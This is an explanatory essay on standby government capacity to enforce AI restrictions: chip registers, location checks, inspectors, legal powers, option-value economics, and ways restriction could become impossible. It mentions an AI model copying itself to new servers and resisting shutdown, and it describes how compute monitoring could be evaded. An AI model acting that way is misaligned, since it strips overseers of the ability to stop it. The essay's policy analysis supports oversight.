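# Building standby capacity to enforce AI restrictions

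## What standby enforcement capacity is

Standby enforcement capacity is the equipment, records, staff and legal powers that a government puts in place in advance so that it can restrict AI development quickly if it judges a restriction necessary. The main proposals, from 2025 and 2026, focus on the computer chips used to train the largest AI models, because a government can find, count and withhold chips more easily than software or ideas. Building the capacity does not commit a government to using it, so supporters see it as a way to keep the option open while the evidence about AI risk is incomplete. Critics worry that a government able to impose a restriction quickly will do so on weaker grounds than if it first needed years of preparation.

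### Chips, compute, training and inference

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, a program works through examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Pre-training, the stage that needs the most computing power, involves running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. Post-training, which needs less computing power, then refines the model for particular uses. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code.

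Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. AI chips are processors built to do these calculations, and most of them are in data centres.

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models of its time, divides its chips among serving customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. A regulator who wants to stop training but leave existing services running has to separate two activities that one company carries out with the same kind of equipment.

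Training and running a model also differ greatly in scale. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). The weights of the leading freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Most proposals target training because once a dangerous model exists, a government would have to watch far smaller groups of chips and could hardly prove that every copy was gone.

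### Why regulators look to chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the general case for governing AI through computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical, so a government can keep them from a particular user, which is much harder with data, algorithms or a trained model. Officials can also measure and verify amounts of computing power. A few companies dominate several steps of chip production, including design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon.

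AI compute is concentrated among a few chip designers and owners. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's total, and Google's and Amazon's chips make up much of the rest. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. New chips are even easier to monitor than existing ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that nobody can build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex, and proposes tracking each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation.

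High market shares can be falsely reassuring, though. Epoch AI's ownership data do not cover all the world's chips, and Barnett notes that even a small untracked share of a very large stock could be enough for one big unmonitored training run.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing legal thresholds, including those in the European Union's AI Act, and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. But developers can reach the same capability with less training compute by using more compute at inference. In the paper's example, a capability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model calculates for longer each time someone uses it. An enforcement capacity designed only to count training compute could miss such a model.

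### The four components, and a month with and without them

Standby capacity has four components:

- records, chiefly a chip register, which is an official record of each AI chip, its owner and its declared place;
- technical controls, which include location verification (checking where a chip is, by timed signals or physical inspection) and devices or software that can limit what chips do;
- skilled people who can inspect a data centre or a developer and understand what they find there;
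- legal powers to demand information, enter premises and order a training run to stop.

Suppose a government decides on 1 June that every training run on its territory above a set amount of compute must stop by the end of the month. If it has the four components, its officials start with the register, which lists the data centres with enough chips for such a run. The legislature passed the necessary law years earlier, so the ministry can serve orders within days on the owners of the chips and the developers who rent them. It needs to reach both because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. In the second week, inspectors who already know the sites confirm that the training clusters have stopped, and leave the machines that serve customers running. Location checks show whether anyone has moved chips out of a declared building.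 By 30 June the ministry has confirmed the stop at most sites and has a short list of doubtful ones to revisit.

Without the components, the same government spends June finding out where the chips are. Officials ask manufacturers for sales records and cloud companies for customer lists, but cannot tell whether the answers are complete. Government lawyers search for an old statute that is broad enough to use. Few government employees can distinguish a training run from inference, so the ministry can check compliance only with an order to switch off whole data centres. Barnett treats that as a last resort because it also ends the economic benefits of AI systems already in use. Meanwhile, some training runs finish, and the problem changes from stopping a few large clusters to controlling model files that can run on a handful of chips.

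The smooth operation assumed in the first version of June would depend more on people than on technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that chip-level controls are feasible in principle, but that some are much less mature than others in practice. So a government that built its capacity this year would have to rely mainly on paper records, site visits and equipment at the data centre.

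### Which parts can lie dormant

Only some of this capacity can stay unused until it is needed. Monitoring capacity, such as a chip register or location checks, has to run all the time. Restriction capacity, such as a power to stop training runs or a control that limits chips, stays off until a government activates it. Three of the four components include both kinds.

| Component | Has to run all the time | Can stay off until activated |
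|---|---|---|
| Records | Chip register, with reports of every sale, transfer and disposal | Nothing |
| Technical controls | Location verification; routine renewal of chip licences | Refusal of licences; limits on what chips can do |
| Skilled people | Routine inspections; training of new inspectors | Extra inspections to confirm that a stop has taken effect |
| Legal powers | Duty to register chips and admit inspectors | Power to order training runs to stop |

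"Dormant" therefore describes only half of what advocates propose, because the other half costs money and places duties on companies from the first day, even if no restriction is ever imposed.

Officials have to keep updating a chip register because the stock of chips grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a register left unchanged for two years would cover less than a tenth of existing compute. Location checks also have to run continuously. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) observes that if a large number of chips stopped reporting their locations, this would alert the authorities to an attempt at evasion. But the authorities can notice the gap only if those chips had been reporting until then.

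*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes traceability tools, which make chips and their users visible but don't restrict them, from the legal authority to act on that information, and argues that neither is adequate alone. Offline licensing, one of the mechanisms it describes, can closely combine the two. Each chip is licensed for a limited amount of computation, after which it shuts down or slows severely until its operator obtains a new licence from the authority. In normal times the authority could approve renewals automatically, and in an emergency it could refuse them. The power to refuse is dormant until then, but the renewal system has to work every day, and a fault in it could idle chips that nobody had decided to restrict.

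Monitoring is also useful for measures short of a complete stop. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. A register therefore has some value even if no emergency comes, and a government that builds one for emergencies will also be able to intervene in milder ways and more often.

### Where the idea comes from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposed an "Off Switch" for AI in May 2025. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two members of MIRI's technical governance team, defines it as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to shut down sufficiently dangerous AI projects worldwide if this is judged necessary. The switch could have levels that differ in how long a stop lasts and which activities it covers.

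Their main request is that humanity "preserve the option to halt". A halt is a coordinated stop to training more capable models, and their version would also cover dangerous deployment. They write that building the capacity to halt requires neither an immediate shutdown nor agreement about the size of the risk. They favour a halt that might last decades, but they ask for the option first because they see too little political will for the halt itself. A sceptic may reasonably doubt that people who hold this view would leave the capacity unused for long, but the argument for building it does not depend on their motives.

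Barnett and Scher leave most of the engineering and nearly all of the politics for later. Their open questions include the detailed design, who should control the switch, what evidence should trigger it, and how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. They also ask which components have long lead times, whether a US-only version could serve as a start, and whether a US president could legally halt AI development tomorrow.

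The "Compute Pause Button" followed in June 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues, most of them independent researchers and one from the campaign group PauseAI, propose a global system to prevent training runs above a compute threshold. It would combine hardware limits, tracking of chips and their users, and legal instruments such as export controls and production quotas. They ask governments, chip makers and developers to start coordinated planning now and to invest early in research and prototypes. They suggest that a register of chip production could start as a voluntary scheme. They leave political will, institutional readiness and mature technology for later. They estimate that offline licensing could arrive within a year through updates to existing chips but would be poorly protected against tampering, while sealed modules that supervise each chip need several years of research.

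*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) breaks the Off Switch down into 35 measures, covering chip location, chip manufacturing, monitoring of compute, monitoring of developers by other means, limits on the spread of models and methods, and oversight of research. It grades 15 measures high for technological readiness, meaning no technical hurdle remains, 12 medium, and 8 low, meaning not even a working prototype exists. Tracking shipments and inspecting data centres rank high, while location tracking and usage limits built into the chips rank low. The paper calls these grades preliminary, and they cover only the technology, not whether any state would admit inspectors.

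Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon, because delay makes tracking harder, and want hardware controls developed before anyone needs them. They cover emergency shutdown only with an initial list of measures in an appendix, where they concede that stopping an AI system that has already spread across personal computers may not be technically feasible.

Two of these papers come from the same team at MIRI, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took their mechanisms mainly from earlier MIRI work, so agreement among the papers adds little evidence that the approach would succeed. In April 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of the May 2025 paper repeated that, if a halt is not politically feasible, work should start with the off switch, because building it could take years.

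### Neither restricting now nor doing nothing

Doing nothing means leaving present law as it is. Companies then take on no new duties, and governments avoid paying for a system they may never use. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Standby capacity partly resolves this dilemma. It lets governments wait for more evidence before deciding whether to restrict AI, but they must decide whether to monitor it before they have that evidence.

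A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is at the other end. Its members would limit training compute, gather existing AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict some research, but current AI systems would stay in use. A standby version would locate and track the chips in much the same way, but the limits would not apply until someone invoked an activation rule. An activation rule specifies in advance what evidence, and whose decision, starts, widens or ends a restriction.

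Some measures fall between the two. The Compute Pause Button includes tamper-proof caps that halt any training run above a fixed amount of compute. Such a cap is in force from the day it is installed, even if no developer reaches it for years. Moving chips into monitored data centres is intended as monitoring, but it also constrains owners who would have kept the chips elsewhere.

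## Deciding whether to build before the need is known

A government has to decide whether to build standby capacity before it knows whether AI will become dangerous enough to restrict. In the 1970s, economists studied the similar question of whether a planner should develop wild land immediately or leave it alone until scientists knew more about its worth. They found that leaving the land alone has an extra value, because the planner can still choose later with better information. They called this quasi-option value, and it is the basis of the case for building standby capacity early.

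### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher introduced the concept in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), examined a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Fisher, in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, took this shortcut.

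Fisher's version of the model has one tract of land and two periods. In the first period, a planner either develops the land or preserves it. Development is permanent, so the planner has a choice in the second period only if the land was preserved in the first. The planner knows the first period's benefits but learns the second period's benefits only when that period begins.

Suppose the planner preserves the land at first. If no information is coming, the planner can only choose the later use that looks better on average, and preserving is worth

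B<sub>1</sub>(P) + max{ E B<sub>2</sub>(P), E B<sub>2</sub>(D) }

Here B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> are the benefits in the two periods, P means preserved, D means developed, and E takes the average over everything that might turn out to be true. If information is coming, the planner can wait for it and choose whichever use really is better. Preserving is then worth

B<sub>1</sub>(P) + E max{ B<sub>2</sub>(P), B<sub>2</sub>(D) }

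Quasi-option value is the second amount minus the first. It is never negative, because choosing the better use in each case does at least as well, on average, as choosing one use for all cases. A planner who has already developed the land gains nothing from the information. Ignoring the prospect of learning therefore lowers the estimated value of preservation but not of development.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, calculated the quasi-option value for a partly hypothetical tract in Mexico, where a wild relative of corn might let breeders produce a perennial crop. They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the tract would bring any benefit and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. The quasi-option value still came to $0.328 billion, so the planner should wait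 unless immediate development brings at least that much more than preservation in the first period. A planner who overlooked the coming research would develop for any first-period gain.

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) clarified what quasi-option value measures by separating it from the value of information in the decision as a whole. As Fisher explains, quasi-option value is what information is worth to someone who has kept the choice open. Postponing and learning depend on each other for their value, because the planner must both learn something and still be able to act on it.

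A positive quasi-option value does not settle what to do. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) reply to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They cite Arrow and Fisher's view that an irreversible project may still be worth doing after the planner has counted the lost flexibility against it. They also agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a well-built decision analysis and should not be added to it separately. An advocate of standby capacity who has already allowed for future evidence about AI would therefore count the same benefit twice by adding "option value" to the total.

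Quasi-option value also exists for people who care only about average outcomes, so the argument doesn't require risk aversion, which is the willingness to pay extra to avoid a large loss, as householders do when they insure against fire. A minister with no special fear of AI could accept the argument, provided that better evidence is coming. Fisher notes that an older concept, also called option value, does depend on risk aversion and can be positive or negative.

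The theory is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann found that some of its conclusions need changing when the planner can choose any intermediate level of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the tendency to hold back from irreversible steps holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Standby capacity can range from a simple chip register to a full inspectorate with controls on every chip, so the theory can support building some of it without showing how much.

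### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the danger from AI has a 10 per cent chance of being real and, if real, would cause a loss of 1,000. Restricting AI costs 100. A restriction averts 60 per cent of the loss if the government has already built enforcement capacity, and 10 per cent if it has to improvise. Building that capacity costs 5. The government learns whether the danger is real before deciding whether to restrict AI.

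If the danger is real, an improvised restriction saves 100 and costs 100, for a net gain of 0, while a prepared restriction saves 600 and costs 100, for a net gain of 500. The danger has a probability of 0.1, so the capacity is worth 50 on average.

But a government that has the capacity may also use it needlessly. Let q be the probability that it restricts AI when the danger is absent. The danger is absent with probability 0.9 and a restriction costs 100, so needless use costs 90q on average. The net value of building is

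50 − 5 − 90q

Building therefore pays as long as q is below 0.5. The limit depends heavily on how likely the danger is.

| Probability that the danger is real | Expected gain from capacity | Building pays while q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 0 (never pays) |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 0.50 |

Two officials who agree on every cost and on how a future government would behave could still disagree about building if one puts the danger at 2 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. With q at 0.2, the first should oppose building and the second should support it. The likely size of q depends on how governments have used standby powers in other fields, and on whether having the means to restrict makes them quicker to do so.

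The whole gain of 50 comes from learning. Someone who had to decide today, with no further evidence, would not restrict at a danger probability of 0.1, because even with the capacity in place, restricting would cost 100 and save only 60 on average (0.1 × 600). The 5 spent on the capacity would therefore be wasted. Restricting without further evidence is worthwhile only when the probability of danger exceeds one in six.

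Evidence without capacity is also worth nothing in this example, because an improvised restriction has no net benefit. A government therefore gains only if it spends on both. This matches a case in Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper, in which an action loses on average but produces a gain in some circumstances. The quasi-option value is then the probability of those circumstances times the gain in them, here 0.1 × 500.

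The example favours standby capacity by assuming that improvisation works so badly. If an unprepared government could avert 30 per cent of the loss, building would add only 30, and q would have to stay below about 0.28. But the example also assumes that a government without the capacity never restricts needlessly, which biases it against building. If such a government sometimes would, only the increase in needless restrictions counts against building.

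### Whether the evidence comes in time and anyone acts on it

So far the government in the example always learns the truth in time and always acts on it. Let s be the probability that it does both when the danger is real. The net value of building becomes

50s − 5 − 90q

If s is one half, q must stay below about 0.22. If s is one in ten, building at best breaks even, and only if the government never restricts needlessly. Delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise treats the chance to gather new information as a necessary condition for quasi-option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

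Barnett's argument for preparing early is in tension with this condition. Barnett maintains that no reliable sign will warn governments before they lose the ability to restrain AI. Nobody knows exactly what a system will be able to do before it is trained, and test results are hard to translate into a level of risk. This is a reason to prepare before the warning signs are clear, but also to expect a low s, since a government that cannot recognise the point of no return may not recognise the danger either. Someone who thinks s is close to zero should see little use in standby capacity, and would have to choose between restricting AI now and leaving it alone.

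Barnett proposes improving the evidence by requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, legally protecting employees who raise concerns, and having outside auditors or resident inspectors check what companies report. In the example, raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth 5, as much as the capacity costs. A proposal that funds registers and controls but not efforts to find out whether AI is dangerous leaves out half of what makes the capacity valuable.

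The decision also depends on where the evidence comes from. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, in which only development produces the information. An oil company, for instance, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field is worth exploiting. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann argue that learning about environmental questions is usually independent, because biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down.

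Researchers can study the safety of existing AI models without training stronger ones, but some facts about stronger models may emerge only after a developer has built them. This weakens the case for an immediate halt, which would also cut off some of the evidence. It weakens the case for standby capacity much less, because development can continue while the government prepares.

The difficulty is how much AI development must happen before there is evidence of danger. In Fisher and Hanemann's analysis, the answer depends on how quickly development produces information. If the danger is evident in moderately capable models, a government can learn from them and then impose restrictions, but if it becomes evident only in a dangerous model, the government learns too late to prevent that model.

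Even clear evidence may not lead to action. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political influence and lobby against restraint, and the public to grow dependent on AI systems. Both would lower s over time. A government could raise s by committing in advance to restrict on weaker evidence, but it would then impose more needless restrictions. In the example, a rule that triggers restrictions in ten more of every hundred dangerous cases is worth adopting only if it triggers them in fewer than about six more of every hundred safe cases.

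### Irreversible losses on both sides

In the land model, only development is irreversible, so preserving the land for another year leaves every choice open. Standby capacity is different because a government has to build something to keep its choice open, and parts of what it builds may be hard to remove.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. If a country delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can have the oil in those five years. The claim that AI threatens irreversible harm therefore cannot decide the matter alone, since opponents of restriction can say the same about restriction. Sunstein had acknowledged in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that every option sometimes carries irreversible harms.

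A surveillance system is one example, because a later legislature could abolish a chip register but could not be sure of recovering every copy of the data. Barnett wants new chips to carry location mechanisms that are always on and resistant to tampering, because a mechanism that owners can switch off gives little assurance. These features would also make it hard for a later government to remove the mechanisms from chips already in use. He also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steering those buyers towards rented computing. Lifting that policy after a decade would not create the small data-centre businesses it had kept from starting.

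These harms arise even if no government ever activates a restriction. Suppose people value the lasting harm from surveillance at 30, a figure as arbitrary as the others. Building is then worth 15 before counting any needless use, and q must stay below about 0.17, instead of 0.5, for building to be worthwhile.

Activating a restriction can do permanent damage too. Developers might close or move abroad, and their staff might find other work. The OECD observes that investment costs can be irreversible where equipment has only one use, and economists often cite fishing fleets as an example. Much of the money in AI data centres has gone into equally specialised equipment. If the permanent loss of an industry raises the cost of restriction from 100 to 500, the net gain in the dangerous case falls from 500 to 100, and the average gain falls to 10. The expected cost of needless use rises to 450q.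 Subtracting the building cost of 5 from the average gain leaves 5, so the capacity is worth building only if q is below about 0.011, or roughly one in ninety.

The result changes so much because the higher cost counts both when the danger is real and when it is absent. A restriction imposed by mistake does far less harm if the government can lift it quickly and existing services keep running. Someone designing standby capacity can therefore protect its option value by making restrictions easy to reverse as well as quick to impose.

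Reversibility is a matter of degree, as the online forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. The post adds that delaying a beneficial action has downsides too, including missing the chance to act at all. A government comparing irreversible losses therefore has to consider how large and how likely each loss is, and how hard it would be to repair. A register and a catastrophe each leave a permanent trace, but a register that a legislature could close at modest cost matters less.

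### Precaution and its critics

Sunstein bases his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on option value. Under it, regulators who face a possible irreversible loss and do not know its timing, size or likelihood should be willing to pay something to stay flexible. He compares the payment to a financial option, which an investor may buy and never use. He calls this approach "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn".

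Standby capacity combines the two attitudes. A government builds the register and trains inspectors now, but waits before stopping any training run. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein describes the principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. Applied literally to AI, it could justify an immediate halt. Standby capacity preserves flexibility without freezing anything, which makes it cheaper, but the danger can grow in the meantime.

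The value of early action depends on the case. Sunstein thinks it may be best to take precautions against climate change now to preserve flexibility for later generations. He also reports an earlier estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that delaying emissions cuts by ten years would cost very little. Appealing to option value could not resolve this disagreement, because each side assumed a different cost of delay.

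Option value is only one of Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversibility. The other concerns losses that differ in kind from ordinary costs, such as the extinction of a species. He does not regard what is lost as infinitely valuable, and no particular policy follows from the idea, but it is a reason to doubt a calculation that scores every outcome on one scale. Someone who sees human extinction or mass surveillance in this way will object to entering it as a number (1,000 for extinction, 30 for surveillance).

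Stronger forms of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until it is shown to be safe. Sunstein (2003) objects that this rules out every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. A regulator who applied the principle to AI would have to forbid unrestricted development because it might be catastrophic and forbid the monitoring system because officials might abuse it, so the principle would not help the regulator choose between them.

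Defenders of precaution reply that critics attack a version few people hold. In *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, responds to a newspaper editorial rather than to Sunstein, but its reply is relevant to his objection. The Center points out that the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement of environmental principles, applies precaution only to threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. It compares the principle to walking around a pool that might be quicksand. The comparison holds only if the detour carries no life-threatening danger of its own, and supporters and opponents of standby capacity disagree about whether building it carries such a danger.

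The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* disputes three of his premises, partly on the ground that some harms cannot be measured against others. If this reply succeeds, the principle is coherent, but it can still give poor guidance when both courses of action carry serious risks.

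The moderate version supports building standby capacity if the capacity is cheap and the possible harm is grave. It also requires advocates to show that their measures are cost-effective, which again depends on q and s. American environmental law offers a useful procedure. As Sunstein recounts, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss the irreversible commitments of resources a project would involve, and courts have insisted that they do so before making those commitments. A legislature could require the same of a bill for standby capacity, so that its members would see which parts they could later undo.

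### Building now or building later

Building standby capacity is an investment that a government can postpone. Fisher shows that the land model is formally equivalent to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's model of business investment, in which a firm decides whether to build a factory now or wait until it knows the price of its product. Waiting can be worth more even if the factory looks profitable today. A sceptic can likewise argue that a government should wait to build standby capacity until the danger is evident.

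The earlier example compared building now only with never building. Suppose instead that the government builds only after learning that the danger is real, and let x be the probability that it is then too late to build. Waiting saves the 5 if the danger never appears and, in this simple version, also removes all needless use, but it risks leaving the government unprepared for a real danger. With the original figures and no needless use, building now is better only if x is above about 0.09. If q is 0.1, x has to be above about 0.27.

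The answer may differ by component. Legislators can draft an emergency law in weeks, so they might reasonably leave some of it until later. Inspectors need time to learn their work, and the history of chips that changed hands without records is hard to reconstruct. For inspection and chip records, x is higher, so the case for starting early is stronger.

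## Estimating how long restriction stays possible

The case for building standby capacity early depends on the chance that a government that waits will no longer be able to restrict AI at all. Barnett's 2026 paper *The Closing Window* gives the fullest explanation of how that could happen. It describes one system of restriction and 15 developments that could make that system impossible.

### The system that has to remain possible

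Barnett starts from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty he wrote with three MIRI colleagues. Member states would limit training compute, gather chips into monitored data centres and restrict some research. They would also track chip production so that new chips go only to those data centres, and let each other verify compliance.

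The draft treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires official approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It also bans keeping more than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. These limits are strict by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban its developer from repeating that training.

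The system works only if dangerous models need large clusters and governments know where they are. Barnett also defines dangerous models broadly, to include those that could cause a catastrophe directly, those that could greatly help someone develop such a model, and those that someone could modify to do either. A model that is itself harmless but speeds up AI research would therefore count, which makes the deadline for restriction earlier.

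### Fifteen ways to lose it

Barnett sorts the 15 pathways into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Existing chips become untrackable; new chip production becomes untrackable | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer computation at inference | Training spread across small clusters; failure of research restrictions | |
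| Dangerous models | Development of a dangerous model; release of its weights; release of a model that can operate without people | | |
| Politics | | Public dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing verification; weak deterrence |

The five pathways in the "almost impossible" column all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy very easily. The reversible pathways depend on engineering faults that someone could repair or on decisions that a government or company could change. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, so a refusal today need not be final. He expects a war between the United States and China to do more lasting damage, because it would end the diplomacy that verification needs.

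The pathways also feed one another. By Barnett's account, eight of the other fourteen could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model.

The ratings are Barnett's reasoned judgement. He measures nothing and gives no probabilities or dates for the pathways. He works for MIRI, which favours a halt, and a list that stresses irreversible losses supports MIRI's case for acting soon. Some ratings are debatable. For example, he rates distributed training as difficult to reverse and better algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, although a published method for distributed training is just as hard to withdraw as a published algorithm. The ratings may differ because governments have more ways to respond to distributed training, such as lowering the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster.

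### Why a finished model is harder to restrict

Three of the five most serious pathways involve a model that already exists. Such a model runs on a few chips, although training it may have taken 10,000 to 100,000. An owner of 100,000 chips could split them into 6,250 clusters of 16, each too small for the draft treaty to require monitoring. Barnett thinks it very likely that a dangerous model could run on a cluster that small. If so, a regulator might have to monitor every such cluster.

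Deleting the model does not solve the problem, because copies may survive. During ordinary training, developers put copies of the weights on many chips and save intermediate versions. A thief or the developer's own staff may also have taken a copy before anyone began watching. For these reasons, Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He says officials would, at a minimum, have to monitor the developer's inference and guard against theft of the weights.

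Barnett thinks that if a model's weights became public and it fit on an unmonitored cluster, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running it. A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would be even harder to stop. He cites a report from RAND, an American research institute, on extreme measures such as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough.

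One partial exception is that some models may become dangerous only when they run for a very long time on each task. That might take a large cluster, which the system would already be monitoring.

### Chips in untracked places

Barnett, too, considers chips already sold harder to track than new ones. Smuggled chips may leave no usable records, and a state that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to open its military data centres. Even an honest state would have to convince its rivals that it was hiding nothing. Barnett thinks officials with strong political support could recover chips from a few hidden facilities, but that widespread dispersal might be permanent.

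In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of compute at which a method of enforcement stops being effective. They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes unworkable before monitoring known chips or tracking new ones does. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is about 600 times below that 10,000-chip level.

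Investigators would have to cover that gap with sales records, building permits and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's public data don't show who owns hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips. A government with the power to demand sales records could identify many of the owners, who aren't necessarily hiding their chips. If a government tracks every new chip, it has to search only for those sold before tracking began, but their number rises with each month of delay.

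### Training spread across small clusters

Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips must constantly exchange results. Kryś, Sharma and Egan's *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two alternatives. Large companies can link several of their own data centres, and communities can pool computers over the internet. A regulator can still find a large company's data centres, but pooled computers are harder to control because each machine may be too small to monitor and no single operator can switch off the whole run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes another method, "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold.

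Jaime Sevilla writes in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model with 671 billion parameters (weights) over the internet would take 5,000 years with a simple method and a typical home upload speed. A technique called DiLoCo lets each group of chips train alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its results, which cuts communication by up to 500-fold with a small loss of quality. The loss grows as more groups take part. Sevilla estimates by simple extrapolation that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

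When Sevilla wrote in December 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models overall. Compute for internet training was growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for the largest models overall. At those rates, internet training would catch up in five and a half years, and Sevilla doubts it will this decade because small developers would struggle to assemble enough chips.

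The draft treaty's threshold is much closer. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet links by contributors who joined and left as they wished. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, nearly half the treaty's ban threshold and almost 50 times the level at which runs need approval. At 20-fold annual growth, such runs would pass the ban threshold in about three months. Crossing it would show that an unmonitored group could break the rule, but it would not make a model dangerous, since many existing models are above it.

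A wealthy government or company could go further. In a simulation summarised by MIRI, Robi Rahman found that under $4 billion of hardware, arranged in clusters too small to trigger monitoring, could carry out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At the treaty's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, $4 billion would buy about 8,000 clusters, or 128,000 chips. Collecting that many unnoticed would be hard if a government tracked every new chip, but much easier if nobody did. Barnett suggests further responses, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of a distributed run.

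### Better algorithms and the margin under a threshold

A compute threshold has a safety margin, which is the compute needed to train a dangerous model divided by the compute the rule allows. The margin shrinks as developers find better algorithms and data. If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, a margin of *M* lasts

log *M* / log *r* years

A 100-fold margin lasts about 4.2 years if needs fall 3-fold a year, and about 1.1 years if they fall 60-fold. Once that margin is gone, a developer could train the dangerous model without breaking the rule. Barnett cites these two rates as the lowest and highest published estimates.

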